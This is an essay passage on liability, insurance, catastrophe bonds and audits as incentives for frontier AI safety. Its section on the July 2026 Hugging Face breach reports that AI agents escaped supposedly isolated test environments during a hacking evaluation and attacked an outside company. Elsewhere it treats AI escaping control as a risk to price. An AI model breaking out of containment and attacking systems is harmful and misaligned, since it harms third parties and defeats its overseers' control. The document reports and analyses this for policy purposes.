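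The $3 billion measure would still be too expensive. It would be worth buying only if at least six developers worth $1 trillion each shared the liability, and they would have to negotiate with one another. They would also need to observe what happens inside each other's companies, which rivals in a race have strong reasons to prevent.

Friedman's formula for riskiness also has a weakness, because a firm could reduce its share of the bill by becoming smaller but not by becoming safer at the same size. A safety measure that didn't change the firm's computing power, parameters or revenue wouldn't lower its share. The formula would need to include some direct indicator of safety, such as the results of outside tests.

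An obvious objection is moral hazard, since a firm might take less care if it expects its rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals should pay nothing until the responsible firm has lost everything, so that its owners have as much at stake as they do now. He isn't sure this is always wise, because bankruptcy might break up a company whose safety work is valuable, or let a less careful firm buy its assets. But if the rivals started to pay earlier, after $500 billion, the example firm's owners would keep half their company, and the measure would be worth only $0.25 billion a year to them.

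Friedman's proposal also does nothing about extinction, since nobody would be left to collect damages. But if a catastrophe would leave survivors and too little money to compensate them, the two proposals could work together. Weil's awards would give each firm a reason to prevent incidents, and shared liability would give its rivals a reason to check that it was preventing the dangerous ones.

### What could go wrong in court

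Both repairs work only if plaintiffs can win ordinary cases. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely find the first firm liable, the others have little to fear.

The plaintiff must first prove *causation*. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more likely than not to have caused the harm. If investigators thought there was a 40% chance that the example firm's model had carried out a cyberattack, the firm would pay nothing. Under proportional liability, which some courts have used when they couldn't tell which company's product caused the harm, the firm would pay 40% of the loss. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentive if the court estimates the probability accurately.

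If a court applies strict liability and divides the damages among the developer, the company that adapted the model and the user, each pays for only part of the harm and so takes too little care. Negligence avoids this because if only one party was careless, it has to pay for all of the harm.

*Misuse by a third party* may let the developer escape liability. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when someone else misused its product in a way it couldn't have foreseen. Developers have publicly warned that criminals could use their models, so they would have trouble claiming they couldn't foresee it. But judges have some freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to lawsuits over mass shootings, in which gun manufacturers have been treated quite differently from state to state. In 2005 Congress protected gunmakers from most liability for crimes committed with their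 products, and AI developers could lobby for a similar law.

*Limits on punitive awards* are the biggest legal obstacle to Weil's plan. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were far more than nine times the compensation. If an incident did $100 million of damage, nine times that would be $900 million, or 1% of the $90 billion the example firm should pay. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, a group that includes nearly everyone the catastrophe would threaten.

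One precedent that helps Weil is TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), in which the Court let stand a punitive award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages and would have to change.

A fine might be easier to defend than a huge private award. Shavell recommends fines on top of damages for harms where fair compensation is too small to deter the injurer, such as the death of a child. A fine would also avoid giving $90 billion to the victim of a small incident. But a government agency would have to bring the case and prove the size of the risk, so fines would lose some of the appeal of lawsuits.

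*Delay* weakens any award. A case can take a decade, and if the example firm discounts future payments by 10% a year, $90 billion in ten years is worth only about $35 billion today. The measure then saves the owners about $2.2 billion a year, and they refuse it. Courts could correct this by adding interest, but they can't do much about how slowly the law develops, because most cases settle before a judge can decide what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Van der Merwe and colleagues note, however, that the prospect of long litigation can itself frighten a company into being careful.

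### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

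This ought to be an easy case for tort law. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had used a similar scenario, a computer worm escaping from a developer's test environment, as an example of harm for which a careless developer could be liable. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, no outside criminal had misused the model, and OpenAI was rich enough to pay.

Hugging Face didn't sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build better defences and for complete records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Delangue told CNN only that the two companies were having good talks. According to the Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he said he stayed out of court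 because Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire to fight long lawsuits against the largest AI developers, and because he thought cooperation mattered more. He also said that the law should hold companies responsible for such mistakes.

Economists would expect this, because in Shavell's model victims sue when they stand to gain more than the case costs them. They don't consider how a more careful industry would benefit everyone else. Hugging Face would have paid for the lawsuit, but the deterrent effect would mostly have protected other companies.

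Even if OpenAI had agreed to everything, the deterrent would have been weak. If the example firm has a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs it $100 million, its expected cost is $10 million a year. The safety measure costs $3 billion and would reduce that expected cost by $5 million a year.

On 29 September a public-interest law group called LASST sued OpenAI over the hack, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, it wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless. Because LASST was not the victim, it may have to show that it is entitled to sue, since American courts generally require a plaintiff to have suffered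 an injury of its own.

Shavell describes an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, as regulation that a private party initiates. If LASST won, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI must do to contain its agents, and the judge would know less about containment than OpenAI or a specialist agency would.

Defenders of Weil's plan can fairly say that the breach didn't test it. If a court could have awarded tens of billions of dollars, Hugging Face could easily have found lawyers willing to work for a share of the award, and OpenAI would have had to offer far more than $100 million to settle. But the breach shows how little the present law does, even when the injurer is known and rich.

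### Bills in Congress

Republican and Democratic senators spent September 2026 negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most capable models a "duty of care". Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish which steps would count as reasonable.

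The phrase comes from negligence law, but a duty that a cabinet secretary enforces before any harm occurs is closer to regulation. The duty could still help victims, because courts treat the violation of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. But the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. Tort law is mostly state law, so loose wording could block lawsuits that victims can bring today.

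The bill may never pass. The House planned to sit for only one week before the November elections, and President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

On 17 September, after AI executives had called for slower development, Senator Josh Hawley complained that they wanted an antitrust exemption as a reward and proposed instead to "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". Later that month, several senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026). On 7 October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

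A government backstop, in which the state covers losses above some limit, would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm. The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear plants to carry insurance and caps what they owe after an accident. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the law limited the example firm's loss to $100 billion, the safety measure would be worth only $50 million a year to the firm's owners. A backstop could preserve most of the incentive if the government paid only after the firm had lost everything, or charged the firm a fee that fell as it became safer.

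### Can liability replace regulation?

Some opponents of regulation now argue for liability instead. The investor Joe Lonsdale made this case in an interview that another investor, David Sacks, promoted in September. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, calls the choice false, since aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, replied that cars, planes, drugs and finance all have government standards, compliance checks and accident investigations as well as liability.

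Marcus had already argued the point with Hawley at a Senate hearing in 2023. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation could take ten years or more. Hawley replied that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like a hundred-billion-dollar lawsuit. That sum is close to the award that would persuade the example firm, but no court could easily grant it under present law.

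Legal scholars disagree along similar lines. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but would use tort law to fill the gaps. They also doubt that Congress should protect developers from lawsuits in return for meeting a certified standard, since developers would then have little reason to exceed it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. But he accepts that liability can't pay for safety research that benefits everyone, and that regulators might have to approve models in advance if warning incidents turn out to be rare.

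Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, offers a way to decide. In this model the regulator can't tell dangerous firms from safe ones and has to set one standard for all, while each firm knows its own risk but expects to pay only:

q × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller)

If firms are certain to be sued and can pay for the harm in full, liability alone is best. If their expected payment is far below the harm, liability adds nothing to regulation. In between, the best policy combines liability with a safety standard. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires.

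For the example firm's catastrophe, the expected payment is at most a tenth of the harm even if a lawsuit is certain, and a twentieth if q is one half. Regulation would then have to provide nearly all of the firm's incentive to prevent the catastrophe, unless Congress and the courts adopt something like Weil's awards. For a $100 million break-in, the firm can pay in full, and only the chance of a lawsuit is in doubt. If half of such incidents lead to a successful claim, Shavell's rule is to double the damages, which is well within the Supreme Court's limits. Congress could write that into law without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

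## Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers pay most of the money that tort victims receive, about 90% by some estimates, so they have a reason to want fewer accidents. A company that fears lawsuits also deals with its insurer long before any case reaches court. Some scholars and insurance entrepreneurs hope that insurers could therefore supervise frontier developers and adapt faster than a legislature can.

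### How an insurer can prevent accidents

Once an insurer has sold a year of cover at a fixed premium, every accident it prevents saves it a claim. It can inspect its customers, charge careful ones less, refuse anyone who lacks a particular safeguard, and pay for research into safer equipment. Trout, Dattani and Kvist give several historical examples in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, which opened in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories to research electrical hazards and certify products, and in 1959 American insurers set up an institute that rated cars' crash safety and lobbied for airbags.

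Some evidence also comes from individual customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer while monitored.

Insurers don't always behave so usefully. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that didn't pay for the work can offer a lower premium and may take the customer. Insurers also lose money on claims rather than on harm itself, so they may find it cheaper to help a customer avoid lawsuits than avoid accidents. In one study that Trout cites, insurers that covered employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued.

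### When cover makes a firm careless

Suppose the example firm also faces a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $60 million a year would halve that chance and save $100 million a year in damages on average. The firm can afford the damages, so without insurance it buys the precaution.

Now suppose a policy covers the whole loss, and the insurer can't see what happens inside the firm. The precaution no longer saves the owners anything, so they drop it. The insurer anticipates this and charges the full expected loss, $200 million a year. The firm pays $40 million a year more than it would have cost to stay uninsured and careful, and the public faces twice the danger.

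One remedy is a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. Here it would have to be at least $12 billion, which leaves at most $8 billion of real cover. An insurer that can inspect the firm could instead cut the premium by $100 million if the firm takes the precaution.

However, inspection only restores the care the firm would have taken without insurance. Insurance can improve on that only if something else is already wrong, for example if the managers think an accident is one-tenth as likely as it is.

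| | What the precaution seems to save the firm | Does it pay $60 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, managers know the odds | $100 million | Yes |
| No insurance, managers too optimistic | $10 million | No |
| Full insurance, insurer can't inspect | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance, insurer inspects and knows the odds | $100 million | Yes, even if managers are too optimistic |

The optimistic managers wouldn't choose to buy this policy, because they expect to lose $20 million a year to such accidents and the premium is at least $100 million. Insurance would do the most good at firms that don't want it, which is the main argument for making it compulsory.

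### Trout's two questions

Trout turns this reasoning into a two-step test. The first step is to identify why firms take too little care before they have insurance, and the second is to ask whether an insurer can correct that by more than the moral hazard it adds. His best evidence that the answer varies comes from pollution. Studies find that insurance for frequent, minor pollution makes firms less careful or helps only a little, while insurance for rare and costly accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to make them safer. He suggests that insurers are more attentive when a single claim could hurt them, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more scrutiny.

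He estimates that no company can buy more than $20 billion of insurance cover, so he first asks whether frontier AI developers could pay damages of that size themselves. In 2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but that OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, and Anthropic, worth about $60 billion, might go bankrupt unless investors rescued them.

Those doubts are now much weaker. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that OpenAI was seeking funding at that valuation, and Anthropic's share offering put its value in the same range. Reuters also reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, compared with about $2 billion in Trout's paper. A scandal that led to $20 billion of damages would lower these valuations, but either company could probably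 still pay, though smaller developers might be unable to.

Trout therefore thinks other problems matter more: the race for market share, the leakage of safety research to competitors who didn't pay for it, the reputation that all developers share, and the overconfidence of start-up founders. His intuition is that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. As evidence that safety is neglected, he points to hurried safety tests and to a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. A single insurer that covered every developer would gain from such research no matter which developer used it.

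This ranking depends on the size of the test, which Trout set at $20 billion because insurers could cover that much. The test therefore shows which problems insurers can fix, but a problem they can't fix may still be the biggest. For the example firm's catastrophe, inability to pay removes nine-tenths of the owners' reward for the safety measure, and a $20 billion policy would restore very little of it. If the firm adopted the measure, expected claims would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million. A fair premium would fall by the same amount, adding only $10 million to the reward.

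A fair premium doesn't slow the race either, as Trout accepts, because each firm still faces the same trade-off between safety and speed. A condition in the policy could slow it, provided every developer has to accept the same one. The insurer would then be writing the common rule needed in the race models. But it would have little reason to write a strict one. It bears only a five-hundredth of society's loss from each developer's catastrophe, so insisting on a measure that costs $3 billion would save it only $10 million a year. It would do better to insist on cheap safeguards and on those that also prevent $20 billion accidents, where it bears the whole loss.

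Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance and safety standards for AI products, and he wrote the article with its founders, Dattani and Kvist. AIUC didn't fund his paper, but he has an interest in demand for AI insurance. Not all of his conclusions serve that interest, since he finds little reason to require insurance for ordinary product failures, which AIUC and its competitors already insure.

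### What insurers offered in October 2026

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, says that developers can buy little insurance cover. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that these companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

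Developers do hold ordinary policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. That may not last. Wolff (2026) wrote in *Managing AI Risks* in April that most insurers had not excluded AI, but by October, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, had introduced optional exclusions for generative AI and was considering another for AI agents. Nick Studer of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that such exclusions would be a "backward step" and said Marsh would tell clients to look elsewhere. Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, so its opposition is unsurprising.

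Existing policies cover catastrophes less well, and Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The table shows how much different amounts of cover would add to the example firm's reward for the safety measure if premiums matched expected claims.

| Cover | Amount | Added reward per year |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit | $50 million | $25,000 |
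| The most a company can buy, on Trout's estimate | $20 billion | $10 million |
| All the surplus capital of American property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | $550 million |
| What it would take to make the owners adopt the measure | $5 trillion | $2.5 billion |

The investor David Sacks suggested that if staff reported a safety problem under the White House accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to directors, leaving them to pay any damages themselves. That would give directors a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage anyone from reporting it.

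### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout expects almost no benefit from a law that simply requires everyone who builds or sells AI to carry insurance for all kinds of harm, with a limit of perhaps $100 million. Insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, sell small policies to many firms and wait to learn the risk from claims. The largest developers would use captives, insurance companies they own, which have no reason to be strict with them.

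He would instead require only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating. Policies couldn't exclude dangers such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure, and developers couldn't meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

No insurer would sell such a policy today. Based on conversations in the industry, Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and mostly to refuse to cover more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force existing insurers to offer joint cover if the developers didn't form one. Either way, a single insurer would probably end up covering all frontier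 developers.

Trout prefers the mutual because most of the successful examples he finds of regulation by insurance involve mutuals. Developers could lend it engineers, and each would have a reason to watch the others, since all would pay for one member's accident. He also thinks a mandate would protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

The same closeness could make a mutual lenient. Under negligence, courts tend to judge a firm's care against what is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep claims low by keeping normal practice undemanding, and it might even oppose one member's improvement because it would make the others look careless. This danger is one reason Trout favours strict liability. Developers who own the only approved insurer could also keep a new competitor out by refusing to insure it, so a regulator would have to be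 able to overrule them.

The required cover is also small compared with the harm. A $2 billion policy would add $1 million a year to the example firm's reward for the safety measure. The premium alone would hardly change the firm's incentive, so the mandate would have to work through what the mutual learned and what it required of its members.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout takes his model from nuclear power. In the industry's early days, nobody would insure a reactor. When the Price-Anderson Act made insurance compulsory, the government promised to pay for damage beyond what private insurance covered, up to a limit. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory insurance. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what the inspectors find.

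The government set the fee for its own promise much more crudely, by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*). An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

In 1975 Congress added a second layer of insurance, which requires every nuclear plant operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own policy will pay. This resembles Friedman's plan to make AI developers pay for each other's catastrophes. Trout notes that operators set up no effective system for monitoring one another until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, even though the shared liability should have led them to do so. He suspects this was partly because they owed nothing until an accident happened.

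After the meltdown, operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares what it learns. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it once got two top executives at a plant's owner dismissed by leaking damaging information about the company to the federal regulator.

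Scholars regard this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it is weaker evidence for a liability mutual than it looks. NEIL insures its members' own plants and lost output, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. A utility already wants to protect a reactor it paid for, so NEIL's members needed less persuading to take care. Stricter government regulation also followed the same accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers. The threat of losing a licence also backed up INPO's efforts throughout.

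The industry's shared interest could also discourage openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

AI developers could in principle set up something similar before they have an accident like Three Mile Island, and Trout urges them to. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety improvements without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers with products that depend on secret methods, so each has more to lose by letting its rivals' engineers inspect it.

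### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI, because it also covers software that changes quickly and that attackers try to exploit. According to Trout's summary of a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cyber insurers can't judge well how secure a particular company is, so they base premiums largely on things like its size and sector. The insurers also provide lawyers who keep damaging findings about the cause of a breach hidden, which lowers the company's liability but makes the next breach harder to prevent.

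Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their risks fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, but that year's claims were only 32% of premiums. This is good evidence that insurers can survive in a fast-changing field, but Schwarcz and Wolff ask whether insurers make their customers safer. An insurer can stay profitable by excluding the worst attacks and charging everyone enough to cover the rest, and Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers have relied on exclusions.

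Trout's better answer is that insurers can set conditions for coverage. Many cyber insurers now cover a company only if its staff must log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. An insurer can require this without knowing exactly how much it lowers the risk. Trout also argues that a premium based on a developer's size would at least discourage it from expanding too fast. But the developer couldn't reduce that premium by adopting safety measures, which is a weakness of any charge based on size.

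Wolff expects insurance to work well for self-driving cars. Accidents are frequent, insurers hear about almost all of them, and everyone knows when software was driving. Insurers can compare thousands of claims and see which safeguards help. She doubts that this will work where accidents are rare, where companies keep them secret or where nobody can tell how much AI was involved. All three are true of many frontier risks, and she wants governments to require incident reports, testing and audits without waiting for a catastrophe.

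Even a well-informed insurer cares only about harm that its customer has to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) comment in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, and that making insurance compulsory doesn't solve this. If courts would hold the example firm liable in only half of cases, the expected claims on its $20 billion policy would halve, and so would the $10 million reward. If Congress shielded developers from liability altogether, a compulsory policy would cost almost nothing and have little effect.

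Weil and Arnold also reject a tax on AI risk, because they think nobody can measure the risk in advance. But an insurer that offers a discount for safety needs the same measurement. Courts deciding liability can wait until the harm happens, so Weil and Arnold's case for liability is stronger than their case for the insurance that would go with it.

### How a catastrophe bond would work

When a hurricane could cost more than insurers want to bear, they often pass some of the risk to investors through a catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond and keep the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors high interest. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Because the money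 would be set aside in advance, victims wouldn't have to worry that the insurer might go bankrupt.

The contract has to define exactly what counts as a catastrophe. The trigger could be a court award, which is accurate but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would allow a quick payment, but the event might turn out to be harmless, or a real disaster might not fit the definition. The contract could also pay when AI's total damage across the industry passes some level, which avoids arguments about blame but makes each developer's own conduct matter less. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable failure moves the money into a locked account and a court later decides whether to release it.

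An independent index of developers' safety practices would set part of the interest rate, to keep developers careful. Under the proposal's assumptions, investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want 10% to 14% interest for taking that risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. If the example firm's safety measure improved its rating enough to halve its payment, the firm would save $5 million a year, a sixth of 1% of what the measure costs.

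Supporters also value the bond because its price would show what investors with money at stake think of the danger, but this signal would be hard to read. Investors in other catastrophe bonds have typically wanted interest of three to six times the expected loss, so a 12% rate could mean that they expect to lose 4% a year or only 2%. For a new kind of risk, the range would be wider. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger, or that they already owned technology shares and didn't want another investment that would collapse at the same time.

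A more basic limit is that investors lose all their money once damage reaches the size of the bond, so it makes no difference to them whether the total is $500 million or $10 trillion. The bond's price could therefore help estimate how often serious AI accidents are likely to happen, but it would give very little information about how bad the worst one could be.

### Government as insurer of last resort

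Some people in the industry have asked the American government to cover liabilities that are too big for insurers, according to Hindustan Times. In a sense the government already does, because it would almost certainly help the victims of a huge disaster and might rescue an important developer. If it doesn't charge developers for this protection, it encourages them to take more risk.

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government require every developer that trains a model above a certain size to pay a fee for each training run, based on the chance and cost of various disasters. In return, the government would cover the damage. For risks for which compensation would be impossible, such as extinction, the fee would be a Pigouvian tax. This is the only form of insurance considered here that could change the example firm's decision. At $9 billion a year, the fee would reward the safety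 measure just as the tax described earlier did.

The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which people also predict what others will say. Suppose 30% of the experts call a certain kind of model dangerous, but their average prediction was 15%. That answer is twice as common as expected, so the people who gave it earn a bonus. In theory, people who hold an opinion expect it to be more widely shared than other people do, so a sincere answer is the one most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

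A developer would still be tempted to lie. The example firm would save about $8 billion a year if the survey put its risk at a tenth of the true figure, and no plausible bonus could match that. Trout proposes instead to ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The developer could then affect only its competitors' fees, so it would have reason to exaggerate their risks. Independent experts would therefore have to outnumber the developers by a wide margin.

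Trout suggests basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficient the training method is. Taken literally, this would repeat the mistake he criticises in nuclear power, unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards, which would require access to the company.

The money would go to safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more when several of them backed the same one. Under the formula Trout recommends, if three developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would bring the total to $9 million. If one developer gave $3 million alone, the government would add nothing. The aim is to direct public money to research that helps the whole industry. Trout recognises that developers could exploit the formula by agreeing to support each other's projects.

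### Who could price an event that has never happened?

Insurers can't rely on claims data to price catastrophe cover, because ten years without a catastrophe would barely help them distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten such years is 99% at the higher risk and 99.9% at the lower. Yet the fair annual premium for $20 billion of cover is $20 million at the higher risk and $2 million at the lower.

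Insurers do price some events with few precedents. In the cases Trout examines, they manage fairly well with dangers they have recognised and studied, even when the odds are uncertain. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers also failed to foresee terrorism on the scale of the September 2001 attacks, and affordable cover disappeared afterwards. Trout adds that neither markets nor governments foresaw these events any better, and he wants insurers to search systematically for dangers nobody has yet identified.

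The probability that an AI system will escape its developer's control is hard to estimate, even once the danger has been identified. Pandemic models can draw on past epidemics and reactor models on known physics, but there is no comparable record or theory for this risk. Whoever sets the price, whether an insurer, a bond investor or a panel of experts, will have to rely on judgement, which may be wrong even when a method gets experts to report it honestly.

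An insurer can set conditions with much less knowledge. After the Hugging Face breach, it could refuse to cover any developer whose test systems can reach the open internet, whatever it thinks of the odds of catastrophe. It would then need someone competent to check compliance. The insurer would lose money if the check was careless, so it has a better reason than the developer to choose a strict inspector. Some reformers therefore want insurers to hire and pay the verifiers instead of developers doing so.

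## Audits and private verifiers

Incentives for safety work only if someone outside the company can tell whether it has become safer. Under the Pigouvian tax, the example firm's owners gain $2 billion a year by adopting the $3 billion safety measure. But if the tax office takes their word for it, they can skip the measure, claim the $4.5 billion tax cut anyway and keep all of it. A developer could cheat on an insurance discount or an agreed speed limit in much the same way.

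The usual remedy is an audit, in which an outsider inspects the company and reports to whoever relies on the result. But in most industries the company chooses and pays the auditor.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $10 million of profit a year. If it honestly fails a client, that client goes elsewhere and the verifier loses $10 million a year. If it dishonestly passes the client and the government finds out, it loses its licence and the full $50 million. Lying is therefore more profitable unless the chance of detection is above 20%. With only two clients, that threshold rises to 50%. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a verifier that specialises in them would lose a large share of its profit if one left.

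If a third party assigns the verifier's clients and pays the same fee whatever the report says, the verifier loses nothing by telling the truth. Even a small chance of being caught is then enough to keep it honest, unless the client offers a bribe. A frontier developer could offer a very large one, perhaps as a consulting contract or a well-paid job. Without a tax, refusing the safety measure is worth $2.5 billion a year to the example firm's owners, 250 times the verifier's profit from the audit.

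Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known example of this conflict. Banks bundled loans into securities, then chose and paid the agencies that rated them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of rating agencies. In one, Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had the knowledge to give better ratings. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

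In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to be paid up front, but issuers still chose and paid them. In 2013 Duflo and her co-authors knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives in any market where the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. They therefore tested such a reform.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited three times a year to sample its air and waste water. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about $480 for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking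 all the readings.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state regulator to try a different arrangement, using all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
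- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some of those plants without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

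| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: share of auditors' readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: share of rechecks just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: share of readings that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

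Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. For the main measure of organic pollution in waste water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act harshly against plants far over the limit. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut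 pollution.

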